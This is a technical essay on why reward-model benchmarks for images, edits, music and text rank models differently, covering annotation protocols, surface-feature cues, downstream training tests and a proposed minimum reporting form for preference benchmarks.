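Rankings of image reward models already differed between test sets in 2023, when Wu, Hao and colleagues published *Human Preference Score v2*, the work that introduced HPSv2. In its comparison of two earlier models, ImageReward beat PickScore on the test set made by ImageReward's developers but trailed it on the new HPSv2 test set.

A reward model may do well on its developers' test set because the training and test labels came from the same kinds of annotators, instructions and images. Human agreement was also lower on ImageReward's test set (65.3%) than on the other (78.1%), so ImageReward's may have been harder. A model with 65% accuracy would do about as well as a person on the first set but much worse than a person on the second, so its average over the two would be hard to interpret.

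### Two benchmarks with the same name

The teams that built EditReward and EditScore, two reward models for edited images, both called their test set EditReward-Bench. A reader who finds "accuracy on EditReward-Bench" in two papers could easily compare results from different test sets. EditReward-7B scores 38.4 on the EditReward team's test set and 78.3 on the EditScore team's.

The scores differ so much mainly because the benchmarks use different tasks. EditReward's benchmark tests preferences among two, three or four edited images and averages the results. EditScore's has 3,072 pairs with separate labels for following the instruction, leaving the rest of the image alone, and overall quality. EditScore's experts labelled images more consistently after discussing them in pairs.

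Kan and colleagues ran 12 scorers on both EditReward's benchmark and EditScore's. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.64, so they agree more closely than those of the two text-to-image benchmarks, but 12 of the 66 pairs of scorers change order. For example, GPT-5.4 beats the open model Qwen3-VL-235B by 42.5 to 34.6 on EditReward's benchmark but loses by 74.6 to 78.8 on EditScore's. Neither team's reward model ranks higher on its own team's benchmark than on the other. EditReward-7B is ninth on its own team's benchmark and seventh on the other, while EditScore-7B is last on both.

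Even within EditReward's benchmark, with the same annotators, two models swap places when the measure changes from accuracy on pairs to an average over three set sizes. On pairs, Qwen3-VL-235B is slightly more accurate than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, by 70.7% to 68.4%. On sets of four images, the smaller model scores 25.2% and the larger one 6.1%, which puts the smaller one ahead on the average. No other scorer exceeds 20% on sets of four, so the 25.2% looks odd and may reflect how the model formats its answers more than how well it judges images.

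### Ratings and choices in music

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, combined four sets of human judgments of AI-generated music:

- PAM has 500 clips with average listener ratings.
- MusicEval's test set has 413 clips with average ratings that experts validated.
- Music Arena has 1,340 votes from users of a live platform, after the builders removed ties and pairs that users called equally bad.
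- CMI-Pref has 500 test pairs on which recruited annotators chose the better piece. When three annotators labelled these pairs again, they agreed with the original labels on musicality about 75% of the time.

The first two sets use ratings and the other two use choices, so the benchmark allows a rough comparison of the two answer formats. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *TuneJury* to compare their own music reward model with earlier ones. The first two rows of the table below come from that comparison, and the last two come from Ma and colleagues. The table reports Spearman's correlation between the scorer and the listeners for ratings, and pairwise accuracy for choices.

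| Scorer | PAM ratings | MusicEval ratings | Music Arena votes | CMI-Pref choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.62 | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.60 | 0.60 | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.49 | 69.8% | 70.0% |

PAM score, an automatic scorer from the same project as the PAM ratings, does better than Audiobox-Aesthetics on both sets of ratings but worse on both sets of choices. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same pattern. This would be expected if ratings and choices measured different things, as the experiments with chatbot answers suggested they might.

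These margins are small, however. On Music Arena, Audiobox leads PAM score by about four pairs out of 1,340, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by about 12. The leads on CMI-Pref are larger, but with 500 pairs they are only around twice their standard error. These two comparisons were also picked from a longer list. SongEval-RM, another music scorer, beats PAM score and Audiobox on all four sets.

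Correlation and pairwise accuracy also test different abilities. A correlation over 500 rated clips compares pieces written for different prompts, so a scorer can do well by recognising that one music generator is generally better than another. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a scorer picks the better of two pieces written for the same prompt. A benchmark builder could separate this difference from the effect of the answer format by pairing rated clips that share a prompt and calculating pairwise accuracy on those pairs.

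How researchers run a scorer can matter as much as the labels. Ma and colleagues report that PAM score matches 63.1% of the Music Arena votes, while Kim and colleagues report 67.1% on a test set of the same size from the same benchmark. This four-point difference is larger than either Music Arena gap in the table.

#### Training on one platform's votes

Kim and colleagues also trained versions of TuneJury that each left out one data source. The full version learned from about 17,500 pairs, of which only 571 were Music Arena votes. Removing those votes lowered accuracy on the Music Arena test from 71.9% to 69.1% but raised accuracy on CMI-Pref from 71.4% to 73.8%. The version trained with Music Arena votes therefore ranks first of the two on the Music Arena test and second on CMI-Pref.

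Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because each version comes from a single training run and such an effect from 3% of the training data would be surprising. Training each version several times would show how much. Comparing these two versions is still more informative than comparing unrelated reward models, because they share an architecture and nearly all their data.

It is also unclear what Music Arena votes measure. Two TuneJury authors labelled 30 of the pairs without seeing the votes. One agreed with the recorded vote on 63% of pairs and the other on 70%, but they agreed with each other on 87%. Single votes by casual users may be noisy, or two people who work together on music AI may listen for the same things. Thirty pairs are too few to say much more, but the best scorers match the votes more often than either author did.

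### Labels that surface features can predict

Some disagreement between benchmarks may come from cues unrelated to quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well a simple program could reproduce preference labels using only surface features of the two responses in a pair, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. They trained it on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, where guessing would score 50%.

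| Source of labels | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

RM-Bench does best, probably because its nine style pairings make length and the number of bullet points much less useful for identifying the better response.

On RewardBench, the preferred response is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a program that always chose the shorter one would score 59.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the builders' attempt to stop reward models from scoring well by favouring length, which they think overcorrected and made brevity a useful cue.

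A reward model with a slight bias toward short answers would therefore score a little higher on RewardBench and could score lower on a benchmark whose voters prefer long ones. PPE includes a crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer responses. According to Frick and colleagues, it chose the correct response in only 46% of the correctness pairs, and in 31% of the programming pairs. On the human votes for French, Portuguese and Italian prompts, it scored 54%, 58% and 50%. Those language samples are small, but they suggest that length is a less misleading guide to votes than to correctness.

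A label can be correct even if surface features predict it. For example, refusing to explain how to make a bomb is usually right, and refusals are usually short. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether MT-Bench voters favoured certain surface features for their own sake or better answers tended to have them. Their program was also trained on labels from each benchmark, and reward models normally aren't, so a reward model may gain less from the same cues.

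They tried to test whether the cues carry over from one benchmark to another, but the labels were similar enough in only two of 20 cases. In both, the program did much worse on the new benchmark than on the one it had trained on. If that holds more widely, many surface cues are peculiar to one benchmark and are examples of the specific component in the formula above.

### Can downstream tests pick the right protocol?

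If benchmarks disagree, training language models with the competing reward models can show which benchmark predicted the results. These experiments are expensive, and few have been done.

#### Nine language models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then ranked the responses with each reward model. For each prompt, the top-ranked response became the preferred response, and one drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected response. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs.

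Chatbot Arena users compared the nine resulting models and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The language model trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with a rating of 1216. The one trained with Nemotron-4-340B, the largest reward model, did worst, with 1172. On the usual scale for such ratings, that difference means the best model would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement over it.

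Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. When they scored each reward model mainly by its weakest category of prompt, the correlation rose to 0.80, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is inaccurate. But nine models are too few to establish that the votes predict the ratings better than average accuracy on PPE's correctness part, which has a correlation of about 0.6. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

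They also measured how well each reward model reproduced the platform's ranking of 20 chatbots, and found almost no correlation with the final ratings. Even when an annotation protocol leaves a ranking of text generators unchanged, as in MultiPref, a developer may therefore learn little from this about which reward model to train with.

The main problem with the test is that it resembles one of the benchmarks it evaluates. Chatbot Arena supplied the votes used as labels in the human-preference part, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and the users who judged the result. If those users overrate confident answers with many headings, a benchmark made from their votes will predict their later votes well, and a benchmark of correct answers will look worse than it is.

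Frick and colleagues checked part of this by statistically adjusting the final ratings for length and formatting. The correlations fell slightly for the human-preference part and didn't change for the correctness part, so a shared taste for style seems to explain only a little of the result. The adjustment doesn't cover confidence, flattery or plausible mistakes that a visitor wouldn't notice.

#### Tests with correct answers

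The downstream tests of Malik and colleagues rely little on human taste. Their best-of-N test uses mathematics, programming, factual questions and precise instructions, for which programs can check the responses, along with one set of open-ended prompts. If how well a benchmark predicts test results depended only on its resemblance to the test, the correctness benchmarks should predict these results best.

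Published benchmarks rank reward models differently, at least among the 14 models left after removing the three bad ones. The table gives each benchmark's correlation, calculated from the published scores, with two downstream results. The second comes from RLHF with PPO, a standard training algorithm.

| Benchmark | Best of 16 answers | After training with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPE human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
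| PPE correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

PPE's human votes have the highest correlation with the best-of-N results, but the differences between the top three benchmarks are too small to be meaningful. Because the best-of-N results mostly measure correctness, visitors' votes may contain more information about correctness than their critics assume, or the result may be an accident of these 14 models, several of which are closely related. The two models trained only on Skywork data do well on RewardBench and badly at picking answers, and they account for much of RewardBench's low correlation.

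Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 across 113 reward models with a much wider range of scores, so the range of scores affects correlations in downstream tests too.

After PPO training, every correlation is negative because five mismatched reward models scored well on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 but produced weaker language models. Three of the five came from a different starting model than the language model in training, and two had trained on different prompts. The other nine all led to results between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was almost no difference for the benchmarks to predict. A similar mismatch may have contributed to the negative result for RewardBench in the PPE experiment, whose nine reward models also came from several model families, but that experiment used a different training method.

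The best-of-N test is also limited, because its results may not carry over to a developer who is choosing among answers from a much better model than the one it used. Malik and colleagues chose a weaker language model to generate the answers after first trying stronger ones. With the stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found, in a synthetic setting, only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently, and the strength of the correlation depended on how they measured accuracy.

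A downstream test also depends on an annotation protocol, because it needs a way to decide which outputs are good. If experts judged the outputs instead of visitors, a developer might trust a different benchmark. The developer could test this by having experts check for errors in a sample of answers from the nine language models in the PPE experiment, then seeing whether the benchmark that best predicted the visitors' votes also predicted the experts' verdicts.

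## What a benchmark must report to be comparable

Published benchmarks often rank good reward models differently, and readers usually can't tell whether the labels, the prompts or the responses cause the difference. Fuller documentation would at least show how the labels differ. Researchers have proposed several forms for recording how people annotate data, mostly for other kinds of dataset.

### Existing documentation schemes

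*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) contains some of the most detailed questions about annotation, for experiments in which people judge a language system's output. Researchers state how many outputs they had people judge, how they chose those outputs, and whether the sample was large enough to detect a difference. They also state whether the judges were experts, were paid, were known to the researchers, or included the researchers themselves, and how the judges were recruited and trained.

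*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists further questions from the form, on what the judges see and how the researchers process the answers, and points out that researchers can fill in most of the form before the study. Benchmark builders would benefit from doing so, because someone who has already written down how to handle ties can't choose a rule after seeing which reward model it favours.

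In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) cover five stages of crowdsourced annotation: formulating the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the data, and releasing and maintaining it. They argue that annotators are not interchangeable, and two studies they review show why it is not enough to report that annotators were experts. In one, people with ties to the Chicago communities concerned labelled Twitter images for signs of gang violence quite differently from social work graduate students trained for the task. In the other, medical experts were more likely than non-experts to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

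Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the people behind a language dataset. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they include the annotators' demographics, and a version of 60 to 100 words can go into any paper that uses the data. The schema in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) is easier for software to read but much coarser. It sorts annotators into exactly one of six categories, such as "Multiple Human Experts" or "AI Model", and covers the quality of the guidelines. MultiPref, which uses two experts and two crowdworkers per pair, fits none of the six. *LegalRewardBench*, in which an AI model scores most responses and a law student checks the result, doesn't fit either.

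After 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) drew up an eight-part checklist in *Measuring what Matters* for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Under the checklist, builders should define the quality they are testing and measure its components separately. If they use human raters, they should also describe the raters' demographics and choose a metric that reflects variation in subjective labels. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect this variation because it allows only one label per pair. Builders could come closer by also reporting accuracy separately for pairs with high and low agreement.

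*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) provides a common file format for recording who ran an evaluation, on which model, with what settings and with what result. None of its five main blocks covers the people who produced the labels. But the format includes an optional file for results on individual items, and if developers stored reward-model scores there, anyone could find the pairs on which two models disagree.

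*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines such results with descriptions of the benchmarks. It traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. The annotation protocol isn't one of these levels, so scores on the two versions of UltraFeedback could be recorded under the same benchmark unless someone registered the versions separately.

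### How often researchers report these details

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from leading language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
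| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out roughly who the annotators were, but seldom what instructions they followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these details from the papers, and on a test set it matched the agreed human answers about as often as two people matched each other. The true reporting rates are probably lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

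Papers that used annotation to evaluate models reported less about it than papers that used it to build datasets. The field's main association introduced a checklist in 2022, but it produced no clear jump in reporting, and improvement slowed afterwards. Some papers were so unclear that trained readers could not agree on how many annotation tasks they contained.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reuel and colleagues examined 635 benchmarks, and the median one had information for 10.7% of the fields in their scheme. They fill most fields automatically, so some of the missing information may exist in places their software didn't search. These reviews cover benchmarks and language research in general, so the rates for preference benchmarks may differ.

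### A minimum report

A preference benchmark needs a shorter and more specific form. Each item in this one guards against a mistake that readers could otherwise make.

| Item | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question and interface | Full instructions and answer options; whether annotators saw the responses together and in random order | Comparing accuracy at finding correct answers with accuracy at predicting what people like |
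| Aspects and weights | Definition and weight of each aspect, or that annotators gave an overall verdict | Missing that a fluent false answer can win on average |
| Annotator pool and screening | Who they were; recruitment, tests, training and pay; any connection to the builders | Taking lay preferences for medical judgment |
| Annotators per item | The number, and its range if it varies | Reading one person's vote as a consensus |
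| Individual labels | Every answer, with a random code for each annotator | Relying on an aggregation rule that nobody can check |
| Aggregation rule | The formula, and what happens when votes split | Overlooking labels that depend on an arbitrary tie-break |
| Ties and discarded items | The number dropped at each step and why; the dropped pairs, if possible | Trusting high agreement on a benchmark that has lost its contested pairs |
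| Human agreement rate | Whose judgments match; how ties count; whether the rate comes before or after discussion and filtering | Comparing figures that measure different things |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Each model's choice on every pair; an interval for the gap between models | Choosing a reward model because of a lucky lead |

When an AI model supplies the labels, the entry for the annotator pool should give the model's exact version, prompt and sampling settings, and describe how the builders checked the labels.

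Individual labels are the most useful thing to report, because readers can use them to work out the number of annotators and the agreement rate, and to test other aggregation rules. Jha looked at four datasets for comparing annotator pools and could use only two. In one of the others, no two people had judged the same item. The other, the release of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined, had combined scores but no annotator identities.

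The last item asks for uncertainty about the gap because separate intervals for each model can mislead. Suppose P scores 70% and Q 67% on 1,000 pairs. Each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so the intervals overlap. Whether P's lead is convincing depends on how often the models disagree. If only P is right on $b$ pairs and only Q is right on $c$, the gap and its approximate standard error are

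$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

With $b = 60$ and $c = 30$, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, and P is very probably better. With $b = 240$ and $c = 210$, both scores are unchanged, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, and chance could easily explain the lead.

#### The form filled in for one benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its annotation in more detail than many benchmark papers do. The benchmark tests whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user. It takes 2,830 questions from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered those requirements and another that deliberately avoided them, and the first is always the preferred response. People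 then checked both responses.

| Item | Reported | Blank in the main description |
|---|---|---|
| Question and interface | Label set by design; checkers rated each response from 1 to 5 | Whether checkers knew which response was the preferred one |
| Aspects and weights | Factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the user's requirements; ratings don't decide the label | Score at which a response failed the check |
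| Annotator pool and screening | Five annotators and a final checker | Recruitment, expertise, training, pay, connection to the builders |
| Annotators per item | One, since the five divided up the items | – |
| Individual labels | Average ratings for each of three topics | Each annotator's ratings |
| Aggregation rule | None needed for the labels | – |
| Ties and discarded items | Responses rewritten for 156 questions, then for 26 | Why the smallest topic has 767 pairs in one place and 763 in another |
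| Human agreement rate | An AI judge matched the human ratings on 97.5% of pairs | Agreement between people |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Accuracy by topic; intervals for six reward models | Intervals for the gaps between models |

The most important missing detail is whether the checkers knew which response was meant to fail. They gave the preferred responses average ratings of 4.84 to 4.93 for fit with the user's requirements, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. If they knew, they may have rated the rejected responses more harshly. The design of the responses probably explains most of a difference that large, but a sentence on what the checkers saw would show whether they knew.

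On arts and entertainment questions, two of the reward models score 66.7% and 66.1%, each with an interval of more than three points either way. These two models are effectively tied unless they almost always make the same choices, although Ma and colleagues describe the rankings as statistically robust.

### Measuring the effect of a protocol

Readers of a complete report would learn that one benchmark used physicians and another used crowdworkers, but not how much this difference changed the ranking of reward models. Measuring that requires labeling the same items under both protocols.

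Checking whether different labels would change the ranking of two reward models can be fairly cheap, because only the pairs on which the models disagree need new labels. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 pairs with crowd labels, and a developer wants to know whether physicians' labels would change the ranking of models P and Q. If the models disagree on 300 pairs, the developer needs to pay physicians to label only those 300.

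| Labels on the 300 disputed pairs | P right | Q right | Gap on all 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 170 | 130 | P leads by 2.0 points |
| Physicians | 140 | 160 | Q leads by 1.0 point |

Suppose the physicians reversed 70 labels, 50 of them in Q's favour and 20 in P's. If each reversal were equally likely to help either model, an imbalance that large would be rare (3.6 standard errors). Q's new lead of 20 pairs out of 300 is less certain, at only 1.2 standard errors.

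The developer should also have new crowdworkers label the 300 pairs under the original instructions. P's lead under the old labels may have been partly luck. If so, it would shrink under any new set of labels, including one from crowdworkers. The two new sets total 600 labels, compared with 4,000 for the whole benchmark.

When a benchmark compares many reward models, for most response pairs at least two models will disagree about which response is better. The developer could then compare only the leading models, or take each two models adjacent in the ranking and label a random sample of the pairs on which they disagree.

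#### Choosing the largest disagreements

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, take the idea further and label only the most extreme disagreements. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, they then calculate

$$D = \big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|$$

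If A prefers the first response by 0.6 and B prefers the second by 0.3, $D$ is 0.9. Luo and colleagues generated five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 10,000 possible response pairs. For each of the 45 pairings of the ten reward models, they kept the ten response pairs with the largest $D$, which left 450 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge. They ranked the models by how often Claude chose the response each model preferred.

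The ranking changed little across five runs with different prompts and responses, whereas choosing pairs at random gave much less stable results. The ranking also differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well this model handles unfamiliar cases.

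Because the pairs were selected this way, the agreement rates can't be read as ordinary accuracy. When two models disagree and the judge must pick a response, exactly one model matches the judge, so the average rate is 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. Skywork's 24.9% means that when Skywork and another model disagreed, the judge sided with the other model about three-quarters of the time. Skywork may still be well above chance on ordinary pairs.

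The method also ignores small disagreements, so a reward model that makes a few large mistakes could lose even if it is right in most of the smaller ones and has the higher overall accuracy. Rescaling adds another distortion. If a model gives one response an extremely low score, its other scores are all squeezed together near the top of the scale. Most of its preferences then look weak, and the other model's strongest preferences largely determine which pairs enter the test.

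The chosen pairs are probably too easy for comparing annotation protocols. On 200 of them, three AI judges agreed with one another 94.5% to 96% of the time, and each matched the majority of three human researchers 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. When people checked RMB's labels, they agreed with GPT-4 on only about three-quarters of helpfulness pairs. Many of the extreme disagreements may come from one reward model making an obvious mistake. Physicians and crowdworkers would mostly agree about such cases, so testing only on them would understate the effect of changing annotators. A random sample of all the disputed pairs is better for measuring that effect.

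If disputed pairs are harder than average, even a random sample of them overstates how many labels would change across the whole benchmark. Such a sample also doesn't show how a third reward model compares with P or Q.

### Cost and privacy

Builders can write most of the minimum report with little work, because they already know what they asked and whom they hired. Reconstructing the details later takes far more work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their manual work on 72 annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task, and many details were missing from the papers anyway.

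Measuring the human agreement rate requires extra labels if each pair has only one annotator, but a random sample of pairs is enough. With 200 pairs, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a dataset that describes one annotator as a Finnish-speaking cardiologist in her sixties practically identifies her. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for more demographic information shouldn't lead researchers to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. Publishing platform usernames could also hurt crowdworkers, who have little protection when a client rejects their work. A client might look up how often someone disagreed with the majority and refuse to hire them.

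Builders can avoid most of this by giving each annotator a random code and describing the pool only in totals. Readers then can't compare, say, older and younger annotators, but the builder can, and can publish the result if the groups are large enough. In either case, annotators should know before they start what the builder will release.

### One protocol for everyone

Another objection is that pushing for comparable results will lead to one standard protocol, and therefore one set of values. If every benchmark builder asked American graduates for an overall verdict, benchmarks would be easier to compare, but they would all miss the same things.

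The minimum report doesn't require a common protocol. A benchmark builder can use doctors or lay adults in Bangalore as annotators, as long as the builder reports which. Reuel and colleagues similarly designed their scheme so that a partly completed record is still useful.

Benchmark builders could make their results easier to compare by adding the same 200 pairs to each benchmark and labelling them under their own protocols. This would show how often the protocols give different labels, without treating either protocol as the standard. It would be less informative about how reward models rank, because two models that disagree on 15% of pairs would disagree on only about 30 of the 200.

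### Whether there should be a ranking at all

People want different answers to the same question, so perhaps no reward model is best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on these varied preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, AI models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical level. An AI model then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

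Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of 24 reward models, picked the more suitable of two responses 70.0% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once, did so 69.8% of the time. Qwen3-235B picked the best of four responses 49.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the Skywork model. But it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

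RMGAP handles differences between users by stating in the prompt what the user wants. When the prompt asks for an explanation for teenagers, for example, annotators with different tastes can agree on the label, and a single ranking makes sense. However, AI models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the data. Zhou and Li say they don't know whether human-written text would change the ranking.

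Four of the reward models tested on RMGAP were also ranked in the maximum discrepancy competition, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in the competition, beats two of the other three on RMGAP. The two tests used different prompts, responses, selection methods and labels, so readers could not determine why the rankings differ even if both tests were perfectly documented.

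*Personalized RewardBench* is harder because its prompts leave out the user's requirements. The main test also withheld the user's earlier questions from the reward models. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, still scored 72% to 76%, depending on the topic. If the labels reflected only individual taste, a model with no information about the user should score about 50%.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what particular users want and what most people want. The preferred responses were also somewhat better in general, scoring 0.27 to 0.67 points higher than the rejected ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Gemini-3-Flash may have had an additional advantage because it wrote both responses.

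Giving reward models the user's past questions lowered their accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements. This suggests that many reward models can use a stated preference but can't easily infer one.

Ma and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with how well the models worked in practice. Spearman's correlation was 0.26 when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they were used to train a language model. Two older personalised test sets had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

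If different users would rank reward models differently, an average over all of them may be a poor guide for anyone. A developer choosing a reward model for a legal chatbot can choose sensibly using separate rankings for lawyers and their clients. Those rankings require individual labels and a description of the annotators, so the minimum report is more useful when users differ.

### What matters most for safety labels

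For labels such as "harmful", the exact question annotators were asked deserves the most space in a benchmark's report. Annotators may take "harmful" to mean offensive, illegal, or dangerous if someone acts on it, and they may judge the user's request when the builder meant the response. Bean and colleagues note that harmlessness has no agreed definition. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions won't reveal such misunderstandings, because people who misread a term can misread it the same way every time. Builders should therefore publish their definition along with several borderline examples.

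A benchmark should also publish every annotator's label, and preferably their reasons, because a majority vote can hide the one annotator who noticed a dangerous error. A developer can then treat any serious warning as decisive. Individual labels also allow checks like the one by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which removing inconsistent annotators changed many harm labels. The researchers recommend repeating some items in a later session, and rewording some, to find answers that don't reflect a stable view.

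The description of the annotator pool should cover relevant experience as well as demographics. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to recognise it as abuse. They also cite a study in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better hate-speech models. For instance, a benchmark builder could ask annotators whether they have moderated abusive content, without asking whether they have experienced abuse themselves.

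A benchmark should report how many requests its builders removed on each topic, because they often remove the hardest safety cases, as happened with PPE and RewardBench 2. These counts would show readers whether the benchmark still tests borderline requests, such as a nurse asking which drug doses are fatal.
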